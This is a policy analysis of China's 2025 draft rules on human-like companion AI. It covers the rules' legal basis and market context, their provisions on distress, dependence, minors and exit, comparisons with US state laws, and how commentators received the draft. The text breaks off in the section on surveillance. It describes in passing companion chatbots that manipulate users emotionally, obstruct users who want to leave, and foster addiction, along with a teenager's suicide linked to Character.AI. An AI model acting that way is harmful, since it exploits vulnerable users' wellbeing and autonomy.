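# How China's draft rules for human-like AI were received: "emotional safety", chatbot design and political control

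## The draft rules of December 2025 and the Chinese AI rules before them

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for "anthropomorphic interactive services", meaning AI products that imitate a human personality and way of talking and engage users emotionally. The most familiar are companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner, relative or confidant. The draft's 32 articles covered subjects as varied as suicide, pop-up reminders, training data and national security, which partly explains why people read it so differently. Some commentators thought the regulator was moving from policing content to protecting feelings. Others saw design ideas that foreign lawmakers could borrow, or another instrument of Communist Party control. The public had until 25 January 2026 to comment. The CAC and four other agencies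 issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

### How a departmental rule comes into force

Under Chinese law, the draft is a departmental rule. NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures* explains that the national legislature passes laws; the State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank just below laws; and agencies under the State Council issue departmental rules, a separate category. The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), a decree revising the procedure for making rules, bars agencies from using departmental rules to add to people's duties or reduce their rights without a basis in a law or a State Council act. It also requires agencies to carry out the Party's policies in their rules and to report major economic and social rules to their Party committee.

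Article 1 of the draft lists eight laws and regulations as its basis, including the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The regulator had to rely on other laws because China has no statute devoted to AI, as 贾 and 龙 (2026), two lawyers at the Han Kun firm, pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a short commentary on the draft.

Chinese agencies must normally publish draft rules and take written comments. According to The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018), the comment period should generally last at least 30 days, though agencies may withhold drafts that must stay secret. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) allowed the minimum 30 days, from 27 December to 25 January, counting both the first and last days. The CAC's notice, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*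 (2025), invited comments by email or by letter to the agency's network technology bureau in Beijing.

The earlier rules on generative AI show what happens after the comments close. The order at the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) records that a CAC meeting adopted the text on 23 May 2023, that six other agencies agreed to it, and that it would apply from 15 August. The State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017) require departments to make a rule jointly when it involves the powers of two or more of them, and a rule that one of them makes alone is void. This probably explains why the CAC published the December 2025 draft on human-like AI under its own name but issued the final text with partners. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of that text, lists the partners as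 the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator.

### Companion chatbots in China

By the time of the draft, Chinese companies had been selling AI companions for several years. Caixin Global's *China’s AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025) divided the apps into role-playing platforms, where users design characters and act out stories with them, and apps whose characters resemble ideal romantic partners or celebrities. Their main audience was young women aged 16 to 25, many of whom already knew the genre from Chinese romance games.

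The best-documented company is MiniMax, an AI model developer that runs Xingye in China and its sister app Talkie elsewhere. According to its prospectus for a Hong Kong stock listing, the two apps together averaged just over 20 million monthly active users in the first nine months of 2025. They brought in $18.75 million, or 35.1 percent of the company's revenue. Only about 1.4 million users paid. Nearly 60 percent of the apps' revenue came from advertising, and the rest from subscriptions and in-app purchases, so the time non-paying users spend there also has commercial value. Users spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the apps, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*, citing the same prospectus.

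Most of those 20 million people were probably not in China. Sixth Tone also cited the tracking site Aicpb.com, which put Xingye at 4.6 million monthly users in December 2025 and Mao Xiang, a similar app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, at 4.7 million. Using the 20 million figure for the number of Xingye users whom the draft would protect would overstate it roughly fourfold.

The listing drew investors' attention to the draft. MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, had both filed to go public in Hong Kong that same month, and CNBC's *China to crack down on AI chatbots around suicide, gambling* reported the rules and the two filings together. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said its technology ran on around 80 million devices but gave no figure for monthly users. Neither company answered CNBC's question about how the rules might affect its plans. MiniMax's shares began trading in the middle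 of the comment period, on 9 January 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

The usual figure for the whole sector is the research firm QuestMobile's estimate of 70.3 million active users of AI social apps in November 2025. Caixin Global's *China Proposes Rules on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) reported this estimate and ranked these apps third among the categories of AI application in the country. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the Aicpb.com numbers, which give two of the leading apps a combined total of little more than nine million. Either the two firms count differently or "AI social apps" includes much besides companions, so it seems safer to treat 70 million as the size of a loose category than as a count of people with an AI partner.

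The category was not growing, either. QuestMobile had counted 71.9 million users in August, against more than 650 million for AI search engines and assistants, and both Xingye and ByteDance's rival app had lost more than 12 percent of their monthly users in the year to June. Caixin Global blamed formulaic conversation, bots that forgot what users had told them, and young users with little to spend. Use of general-purpose AI, however, was growing. TechNode (2026) reported QuestMobile's count of 499 million monthly users for stand-alone AI apps in May 2026, up 85.4 percent in a year, with 382 million for the Doubao assistant alone. The difference in scale matters because the draft's reach depends on whether an ordinary assistant counts as an anthropomorphic interactive service.

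The State Council's "AI+" plan, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, called for faster development of companion AI and for its use in emotional support. Local regulators, meanwhile, watched companion apps for sexual content. In June 2025 the Shanghai cyberspace office summoned the operator of one app, Zhumengdao, and ordered it to overhaul its moderation.

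### The rules already in place

China had been regulating AI one application at a time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists rules on recommendation algorithms from 1 March 2022, on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media) from 10 January 2023, and on generative AI from 15 August 2023. The generative AI rules required model outputs to uphold the core socialist values, the Party's official list of values, but gave companies no way to test for them. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, provided a test some months later in a document on how to check training data and outputs for illegal content. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe this as the usual method by now, with the regulator writing a general duty and a technical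 standard supplying the detail. When rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, the matching standard took effect on the same day. Terms left undefined in the draft may therefore be defined in another document.

The companion rules also have a precedent outside AI policy. China strictly limits how long minors may play video games, bars them from using phones during school, and requires mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The earlier generative AI rules included a vague call to combat addiction, but it lacked details and was never enforced. According to Singer and Sheehan, the draft was the first attempt to regulate AI systems with the tools used for gaming.

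The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an influential catalogue of AI risks published by a leading Chinese standards body in September 2025, also helped lead to the draft rules. Its listed risks include "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" and the power of such products to influence what users do. Singer and Sheehan trace the entry partly to American events. Chinese policy discussions often cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after growing attached to a character on the companion service Character.AI, while no incident in China had received comparable publicity.

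### Whom the draft covers

Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China that simulate human personality traits, patterns of thinking and communication styles, and that interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio or video. Geopolitechs, which published a full unofficial translation, read this as excluding companies' internal systems, products for overseas users, and tools such as speech-to-text that are not designed to seem human. The rules would cover a virtual pet if it keeps up a continuing emotional exchange, but not otherwise. 贾 and 龙 noted that the wording can also reach a foreign company serving users in China.

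The draft does not define "emotional interaction". Nearly every public chatbot imitates human conversation, and most will respond to feelings if a user brings them up, so the draft could cover general assistants, although Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would apply it that broadly. Articles 12 and 18 add duties for "emotional companionship services", a term the draft also leaves undefined but which seems to mean chatbots designed as companions.

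Among the remaining general provisions, Article 3 sets out an "inclusive and prudent" approach, with regulation graded by type and level of risk. Article 6 encourages providers who have fully demonstrated safety to expand into cultural communication and companionship for the elderly, within an "application ecosystem" that fits the core socialist values.

### What providers may not do

Article 7 covers both providing and using the services. Its first three items ban certain content: material that endangers national security, harms national honour, undermines ethnic unity, supports illegal religious activity or spreads rumours that disturb the economic and social order; obscenity, gambling, violence and incitement to crime; and insult or defamation. The next three cover how a service treats its users. Providers may not make false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, or offer services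 that damage their relationships with other people. They may not encourage, glorify or hint at suicide and self-harm, or harm users' dignity or mental health through verbal violence or emotional manipulation. They also may not push users into unreasonable decisions through manipulative algorithms, misleading information or "emotional traps". The last two items ban extracting classified or sensitive information and any other breach of law.

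The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025), opened its summary with the national security items and mentioned neither addiction nor the two-hour reminder.

Article 8 requires providers to have internal management systems for areas including algorithm review, ethics review, data security and fraud prevention, with moderation staff in proportion to the size of the service. Article 9 makes providers responsible for a product throughout its life, from design to shutdown. It also bars them from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence. Providers must be able to protect mental health, guide users on emotional boundaries and give early warning of dependence.

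### Training data and consent

Article 10 requires providers to train on datasets that conform to the core socialist values and reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Providers must also clean, annotate and diversify their data, guard against poisoning (the planting of corrupt examples), and assess the safety of any synthetic data they use. Data sources must be lawful and traceable.

Articles 14 and 15 cover users' conversations. Providers must encrypt interaction data, control access to it, and let users delete their chat history. They may not share the data with third parties without explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise. Guardians can ask providers to delete a minor's history. To train a model on conversations or sensitive personal information, a provider needs the user's separate consent, meaning specific permission beyond acceptance of the general terms of service.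 This reverses the existing practice, in which Chinese companies use such data by default and let users opt out. Article 15 also requires a yearly audit of how the provider handles minors' personal information.

### Distress, dependence and the human takeover

Article 11 requires providers to do more as the risk to a user increases. They must always be able to recognise a user's state and, while protecting privacy, assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence on the service. If they find extreme emotion or addiction, they must take "necessary measures" to intervene, though the article does not list these measures. If they detect a high-risk tendency that threatens the user's life, health or property, they must promptly send prepared replies that comfort the user, encourage seeking help and offer professional assistance. If a user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm, a human operator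 must take over the conversation, and the provider must promptly try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact.

In the Chinese text, the takeover applies to every user, though Sixth Tone's account linked it to minors and older users. For those two groups, providers must also collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact when these users register.

### Minors and older users

Article 12 requires a minor mode, with options for periodic reminders of reality and time limits. A provider that offers emotional companionship to minors, defined in Chinese law as people under 18, needs the guardian's explicit consent. It must also let guardians receive safety alerts in real time, read summaries of the minor's use, block particular characters, limit hours and prevent spending. The provider must be able to identify minors even if they have not declared their age. It must switch a user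 who seems to be a minor to minor mode and allow the user to appeal.

Article 6 of the draft encourages companionship services for the elderly, but Article 13 forbids services that simulate an older user's relatives, such as a son or late wife, or "persons with specific relationships" to them. Article 13 also requires providers to guide older users towards naming an emergency contact, and to notify that contact when there is danger to life, health or property.

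### Disclosure, reminders and exit

Providers must tell users prominently that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. Article 16 also requires a pop-up or similar notice at first use, at each new login, and whenever the provider detects signs of excessive dependence. Article 17 requires the provider to prompt the user to pause after more than two hours of continuous use. The draft does not require the service to stop then, and it sets no daily limit for adults.

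Article 18 requires emotional companionship services to offer a convenient way out and forbids them from obstructing users who want to leave. When a user asks to leave, by pressing a button or typing a keyword into the chat, the service must stop promptly. Under Article 19, a provider that takes a function offline, or whose service fails, must handle the matter properly, for example with advance notice and a public statement. Article 20 requires a complaints channel with published deadlines.

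### Security assessments and penalties

Article 21 of the draft requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office once it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Xingye, with 4.6 million monthly users, would have been far above the second threshold. CNBC and Sixth Tone both reported the requirement as a duty on services above that size, but size is only one of five triggers. Another is launching an anthropomorphic service or adding such a function to an existing product, so a start-up with no users would also have to file. The other three are a major change caused by new technology, a possible effect on national security, the public interest or people's rights (or a lack of safety measures), and anything else that the CAC may specify.

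The assessment covers the number and ages of users, how long they use the service, how the provider identifies high-risk tendencies, what happened in emergencies and human takeovers, how the provider dealt with complaints, and whether it complies with Articles 8 to 20. Provincial offices review the reports every year and can inspect a company on site. App stores must check that a service has completed its paperwork, and must refuse or remove it if it breaks the rules. Providers must also file their algorithms under the 2022 recommendation rules. Article 27 offers them a state-backed "sandbox" platform for testing new products.

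The draft's sanctions are mild on paper, and it creates no fines of its own. Officials can summon a company's head for talks when they find a serious risk. Existing laws apply to violations they already punish. For other violations, the authorities may issue a warning or public criticism and order corrections by a deadline. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Article 32 gave 2026 as the year of entry into force but left the day and month blank.

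## The first week: Winston Ma's claim of a move from content safety to emotional safety

On 29 December 2025, two days after the draft came out, CNBC published comments on it from Winston Ma, an adjunct professor at NYU School of Law. In CNBC's paraphrase, Ma said the rules would be the world's first attempt to regulate AI with human-like characteristics. Comparing the draft with China's 2023 rules on generative AI, he said the new version "highlights a leap from content safety to emotional safety."

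Content safety concerns a chatbot's output, which a regulator can check against a list of forbidden material without knowing anything about the user. Emotional safety concerns how that output affects the user. No such list includes "Please don't go yet", and the message wouldn't bother most people, but a companion app that sends it every time a lonely user tries to log off may be harming that user. If Ma was right on both counts, the Chinese regulator was the first to shift its focus from what chatbots say to how they affect users.

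### How the phrase spread

Other early reports described the draft without Ma's contrast between content safety and emotional safety. On 28 December SiliconANGLE (2025) tied the draft to worries about companion apps and noted that California had already legislated. Caixin Global's *China Proposes Limits on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025), published the same day as Ma's comments, described an effort to curb addiction and protect mental health. Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone for Global AI* gave more space to disclosure, core socialist values and security reviews. It also reported that services would have to tell users every two hours that they were using AI, whereas the draft's two-hour prompt is a suggestion to pause. Reporters could see for themselves that the draft dealt with users' minds, and Ma added a short, quotable contrast with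 the earlier rules.

Some outlets that repeated Ma's claim changed or dropped parts of it. Wilkins's Futurism article, *China Planning Crackdown on AI That Harms Mental Health of Users*, credited Ma but compared the draft with previous laws in general rather than with the 2023 rules. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk kept the original comparison. Mashable's headline, *China drafting first of its kind emotional safety regulation for AI*, combined the claim about emotional safety with the claim that the rules were the first of their kind, and attributed neither to anyone. IBTimes UK's *China Cracks Down on AI* credited the shift to unnamed "legal experts" and softened the claim of being first to "one of the first global attempts". Ars Technica reported instead that the policy might become the strictest in the world. The gaming site Attack of the Fanboy repeated this in *While the US is bulldozing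 regulations to dominate in AI*, keeping "potentially" in the article but dropping it from the headline.

The most consequential change was the attribution of the phrase to regulators. Jan Krikke wrote in Asia Times that the draft focused on "what regulators call 'emotional safety.'" That would make the phrase evidence of official intent, but the published documents do not support the attribution. The Chinese would be 情感安全, which appears in neither the CAC's draft nor the notice above it. The word for "emotional" occurs six times, in the phrases for emotional interaction, manipulation, traps, boundaries and (twice) companionship. Article 9 comes closest to Ma's term by grouping duties on mental health and dependence under the heading of "safety capabilities". The draft does include content safety, the other half of Ma's contrast, in Article 10, which requires training methods that improve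 the safety of generated content.

In its notice, the CAC gave the purpose of the rules as healthy development and standardised use, and Xinhua repeated this in English. "Emotional safety" is a fair summary of Article 9, but it comes from an outside professor and doesn't show how the CAC understood its own draft.

Other commentators described the draft in similar terms. In *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*, the law firm William Fry said the draft was new in addressing the "relationship layer" of AI products, as distinct from content moderation or the safety of the underlying model. Regulators could therefore treat some patterns of "intimacy design" as unlawful even where the content itself is legal, according to the firm. This is a more precise claim than Ma's because it identifies conduct that the older rules would miss. Policy Circle, in *AI regulation*, judged the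 draft's most consequential feature to be its focus on the relationship between humans and AI. Singer and Sheehan, writing two months later, saw a "significant expansion" beyond content controls towards a wider range of social risks.

### Whether the draft was a world first

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned Replika, a companion chatbot with millions of users, over the risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. This was an attempt to regulate anthropomorphic AI in the ordinary sense of the term, but the order applied to only one company and created no rules for others.

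The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, is a general law. It bans AI systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques and requires chatbot providers to make clear that users are dealing with a machine. These provisions cover companion chatbots, but, as Krikke noted, the Act does not treat them as a separate category or list emotional dependence as a harm. William Fry expected European regulators to apply existing law to companion chatbots as evidence of their psychological effects accumulated.

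Ma's claim could survive both of these, but New York's companion law is a harder case. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, enacted it on 9 May as part of the state budget, and set it to take effect on 5 November, more than seven weeks before the CAC published its draft rules. The State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise new ones, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts customer service bots, productivity and research tools, and companies' internal systems. The Chinese definition doesn't require unprompted questions, so it probably reaches further.

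Operators in New York must have a protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, listed the three-hour notice under the words "Interrupt extended use", but the statute does not require the notice to mention stopping.

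California followed with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. According to LexBlog, it took effect on 1 January 2026, five days after the Chinese draft appeared. State of California's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) also uses the word "anthropomorphic", which is central to Ma's claim. Its definition of a companion chatbot refers to a system that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features". Operators must publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

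California requires chatbot operators to give reminders only to users they know to be minors. The reminders must appear at least every three hours and tell users to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* contrasts this with New York, where the duties cover all users. Singer and Sheehan compare California's three hours with China's two without mentioning the limit to minors, which makes the two rules look more alike than they are.

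| | New York | California | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted or published | 9 May 2025 | 13 October 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Date left blank |
| Who gets the timed reminder | All users | Known minors | All users |
| When | At least every three hours | At least every three hours | After more than two hours of continuous use |
| What it tells them | You are not talking to a human | Take a break; this is not a human | Pause your use |

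As CNBC reported it, Ma's claim is false, because two American states had regulated the same kind of product before the CAC published its draft, and one of their laws was already in force. Others also got the order wrong that week. SiliconANGLE called California the first state to pass such a law, but New York was first. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* made the same mistake and added that New York was still working on its legislation. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) had described California's regulations more carefully in October, as "some of the nation's first rules on chatbots".

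These cases are consistent with a narrower claim, that the draft was the first proposed set of national rules dedicated to human-like AI. The United States had no federal companion law, Italy had acted against a single product, and the EU had legislated for AI in general. The word "proposed" is needed because the draft bound nobody in December 2025. Chinese lawyers and scholars tended to claim less than Ma did. 贾 and 龙 wrote that the draft built a regulatory framework for these services for the first time, and noted in the same passage that the EU already had basic AI laws. After the final rules came out, 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, called them China's first dedicated provisions, a claim about China only.

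Ma's claim can also be read as one about what the rules cover. The New York and California laws deal mainly with suicide and with making sure users know they are talking to a machine. Article 11 of the Chinese draft would require operators to work out whether an adult has become too attached to a chatbot, and to act if so. Neither US law requires either step. The draft is also the only one of the three that would have operators prompt adults to take a break.

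California had considered going further. The California Assembly's *SB 243*, a committee analysis, describes an early version of the bill that would have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and against encouraging them to use the product more. That version would also have sent the three-hour notice to all users. Another legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), describes the purpose of a version amended on 3 July, almost six months before Ma's comments, as addressing "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". The law that Newsom signed kept the notice only for minors and omitted the duties on rewards and engagement. California lawmakers had therefore already considered regulating a chatbot's emotional pull when the CAC proposed binding rules on it, including a ban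 on making dependence a design goal.

### The 2023 rules beside the draft

Ma's other claim, about the direction of Chinese regulation, can be tested against the text Ma chose for comparison, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures treat an AI company much like a publisher and focus throughout on what large numbers of people might read. Article 9 makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". Article 4 opens with core socialist values and a list of forbidden material, from subversion to obscenity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Security assessments apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

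The draft requires an assessment whenever a human-like service launches, whether or not the service could sway public opinion, and much of the assessment report is about the service's users. This is good evidence for Ma's claim. Article 11 is too, because it requires providers to judge a user's mood and degree of dependence, so filtering replies is not enough to comply. The Decoder described this requirement as a new layer of psychological monitoring.

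The 2023 rules cover more than "content safety", however. Providers need consent or another legal basis to train on personal information, and may not collect more of it than necessary. Article 4 forbids endangering other people's "physical and psychological well-being". Article 10 requires providers to take effective measures to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on generative AI or addicted to it.

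That last clause matters most here, although it comes at the end of a sentence about disclosing what a service is for, has no detail or follow-up, and leaves the choice of measures to the company. It shows that Chinese regulation addressed dependence on AI more than two years before Ma's "leap". The draft extends the concern from minors to adults and adds assessments, pop-ups and a duty to intervene. The 2023 text has nothing like the draft's human takeover, its ban on simulating an older user's relatives, or its duty to let people leave a conversation.

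The draft also keeps the regulator's controls on content. Article 7 still opens with the familiar content bans, and the 2023 rules would still apply to companion chatbots because these generate text and images for the public. In one respect the draft is stricter. The 2023 article on training data required only such things as lawful sources, consent, accuracy and diversity, whereas Article 10 of the draft applies the core socialist values to the datasets themselves. For a reader who sees the draft chiefly as political control, this change is more revealing than the provisions on emotion.

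### Counting the duties

Sorting the draft's operative provisions, Articles 7 to 25, gives a rough idea of the balance. They contain 40 duties, counting each numbered item in Articles 7 and 10, and each paragraph of the other articles, as one. This total excludes the catch-all at the end of Article 7, which only forbids other breaches of law.

| Kind of duty | Number | Where in the draft |
|---|---|---|
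| Emotional or behavioural | 16 | Art. 7 (items 4–6), Art. 9 (second paragraph), Arts. 11–13, Arts. 16–18 |
| Data | 10 | Art. 7 (item 7), Art. 10 (items 2, 4, 5 and 6), Arts. 14–15 |
| Administrative | 9 | Art. 8, Art. 9 (first paragraph), Arts. 19–25 |
| Content | 5 | Art. 7 (items 1–3), Art. 10 (items 1 and 3) |

Emotional and behavioural duties are the largest group, at 40 percent, and outnumber content duties by about three to one. In the 2023 rules, the same category would include the clause on minors' addiction and part of the item on well-being.

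Some of these classifications are debatable. The two paragraphs of Article 16, on telling users that they are dealing with AI, could count as administrative, which would leave 14 emotional duties and 11 administrative ones. The ban on encouraging suicide is partly a ban on content. Article 23 is harder to classify. It requires a provider that finds a "major safety hazard" in a user to restrict, suspend or end that person's service, keep records and report to the authorities. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and the article does not specify whether the user is in danger or poses a danger. If it includes people at risk of suicide, a provider might have to cut off someone whose conversation Article 11 requires a human to take over. Article 23 is listed as administrative in the table because it prescribes restriction and reporting.

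A count also gives every duty the same weight. The first item of Article 7, a list of political bans, counts once, as does the two-hour pop-up. The figures are good evidence that the CAC had taken up a new subject in some detail, but they don't reliably indicate which subject it cared about most.

"Addition" describes the draft better than "leap" or "extension". Latham & Watkins used the word for the final rules, calling them a "significant addition" to China's AI framework. Under the draft, a company with a companion app would have to keep blocking everything it already blocked and train on data that conformed to the official values. It would also need staff ready to take over when a user talked of suicide. "Leap" conveys the size of the change reasonably well, since a clause and a half had become sixteen duties, but "from" wrongly implies that the regulator had moved on from content. "Extension"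 fits the anti-addiction provisions, which grow out of the clause on minors, but it describes the human takeover and the ban on emotional manipulation poorly.

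## The reading of the draft as political control

Winston Ma's comparison was about what the CAC had begun to protect, but other readers cared more about what the Communist Party stood to gain from the draft. Some of their best evidence came from a newspaper report published before the draft came out.

### The Wall Street Journal report and the early headlines

On 24 December 2025, three days before the CAC published its draft, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing feared AI could threaten Party rule. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) carried the article's opening that morning. The article, Stu Woo's *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025), described rules that the government had finalized in November. They require companies to train chatbots on data filtered for politically sensitive material and to have each chatbot pass an ideological test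 before the public can use it. During a three-month campaign, the authorities had also removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful.

The article mentions neither companion apps nor emotional dependence. It describes officials as wary of regulating too much, in case China falls behind the United States. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), published the same day, put that hesitation in its headline.

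After the draft came out, Improve the News, a site that prints opposing readings of an event, published two on the draft. One praised China for protecting citizens from emotional manipulation. The other attributed the crackdown to "authoritarian fears", "not genuine concern for users", and cited the removals and ideological tests, which the Journal had reported in connection with other measures. The site named nobody who held this second view. The Journal's facts make a political motive more plausible in general, but they don't show why the CAC wrote this draft, because they are also consistent with officials having started work on it after reading about the Character.AI suicide.

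Elsewhere the political emphasis was mostly in the headlines. Gizmodo's *Draft Chinese AI Rules Outline 'Core Socialist Values'* said that products should align with those values, then listed the prohibitions without comment. Most of the prohibitions concern things like obscenity, insults, self-harm and manipulation. In Germany, Heise's *China* mentioned data protection and user well-being before adding, "of course", the socialist values.

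An Asia-focused news site ran a Reuters story, Gao and Woo's *China Issues Draft Rules for AI Simulating Human Personality* (2025), below a line describing government scrutiny of AI personalities as "another way to tighten political control". Gao and Woo do not make that claim in the story. They write that Beijing was trying to shape consumer AI "by strengthening safety and ethical requirements". GDN Online ran the same opening without the extra line, so the line was probably added by the Asia-focused site, and it would be a mistake to quote it as Reuters' judgement.

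Named critics are harder to find. Human Rights Watch, Article 19, China Digital Times and the China Media Project all follow Chinese censorship, but none seems to have published a response to this draft. Writers had made the broader argument earlier in December, before the draft of 27 December, so their pieces are context for it rather than criticism of it. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) cited the China-watcher Bill Bishop, who thought a recent Politburo meeting on internet governance showed that the leadership no longer treated AI merely as an industry to regulate. *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025) quoted Xi Jinping's warning to the Politburo that "Internet chaos pollutes social morals". *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) passed on a report about how the Party was building AI into its "political control apparatus".

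Calling the draft "political control" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean that the draft contains political content controls, that political control is its main purpose, that its monitoring duties create new means of surveillance, or that the state wants to steer people back to marriage and family.

### The political clauses and their predecessors

The draft contains political content controls. Article 1 lists national security and the public interest among its purposes before the rights of citizens. The political bans at the start of Article 7 bind users as well as companies, so a person who gets an AI companion to produce forbidden content also breaks the rule.

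The draft mentions core socialist values twice, as an encouragement in Article 6 and as a duty in Article 10, which covers training data. In *China's Draft Regulations on Human-Like AI*, the law firm Baker Botts told clients that all AI-generated content would have to conform to these values. The draft does not require this, but the 2023 rules do, and they would still apply. The firm therefore described companies' obligation correctly but attributed it to the wrong rules.

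Most of this language is older than the draft. Article 1 of the 2022 draft on deepfakes, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), lists promoting core socialist values as a purpose, alongside national security. Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023) reports that the following year's draft on generative AI required content to embody these values and banned messages that would overturn the socialist system or incite separatism. The companion draft leaves the values out of its statement of purpose, and its list of bans does not mention the socialist system. Its wording is slightly less ideological than that of its predecessors, perhaps because its drafters could rely on rules already in force.

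Article 10 is the exception. The November rules that Stu Woo described already required companies to filter political material out of their training data, but Article 10 would also require them to choose data that fits the official values. Taken literally, this would change how companies work. Woo reported that Chinese developers train partly on foreign sites such as Wikipedia to stay competitive. He also reported that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, and the researchers concluded that companies add much of it after training. If officials judged the training data itself, a company could no longer rely on filters added after training.

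Few people who worked with the rules expected the clause to be read literally. According to Geopolitechs, turning it into something a company could carry out would be a major challenge. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, predicted that the CAC would water it down, because officials would struggle to enforce that much scrutiny of training data. He had in mind the April 2023 draft on generative AI, which would have required developers to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final version asked only for effective measures to improve it. The drafters of a technical standard similarly dropped a proposed blacklist of data sources.

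### Whether control was the main purpose

The view that these clauses explain the draft needs more evidence than their presence. The order of the text gives it some support, since national security comes early in Article 1 and first in Article 7. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also gave it some support when he told the Journal that the Party's "top priority has always been regulating political content". But he was speaking of the Party's priorities in general, and he added that some people in the system care deeply about AI's other social effects, especially on children.

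The political clauses would probably be in the draft whatever its main purpose, since agencies must carry out the Party's policies in all their rules. A Chinese regulation on talking toys would very likely mention national security too, and nobody would take that to be its main purpose. The clauses are evidence of the draft's main purpose only if they go beyond what any Chinese AI rule would contain, and apart from the one on training data, they hardly do.

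The CAC also had little need for a new rule to control political content, since a companion that argued for separatism was already illegal before the draft came out. The draft doesn't ban characters modelled on political leaders or require companies to test how a companion answers political questions after months of friendly chat. One would expect measures like these if officials had been worried about political talk between users and their AI partners in particular.

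Stronger evidence comes from the list of what a security assessment must examine, which includes compliance with Articles 8 to 20. That range covers the training data clause but not Article 7, which contains the political bans. A catch-all for "other matters" might cover those bans, and Article 8 separately requires companies to review what they release. Even so, an agency concerned mainly with political speech would be unlikely to leave its own list of forbidden speech out of the assessment.

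This fits Singer and Sheehan's view that Chinese regulation was widening beyond content. The official explanations also emphasize addiction, privacy and the protection of life, but they are weaker evidence of the government's aims than they seem, because a government with a political motive could have published the same ones. The claim that control was the main purpose has no statement or leak to support it, and the draft has no provision that only a political motive would explain. The claim could still be true, because Chinese rule-making is secretive enough to hide such a motive, but so far it rests on what the Party is like in general.

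### Emotion monitoring as surveillance

The surveillance objection concerns the parts of the draft that look most protective. A company has to track how a person feels and how often they come back to notice that they are becoming dependent on a chatbot. The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, described this as "creating emotional profiles". The draft doesn't use the term, and it leaves open whether a company must store its assessments, but measuring growing dependence seems to require some record of earlier use.

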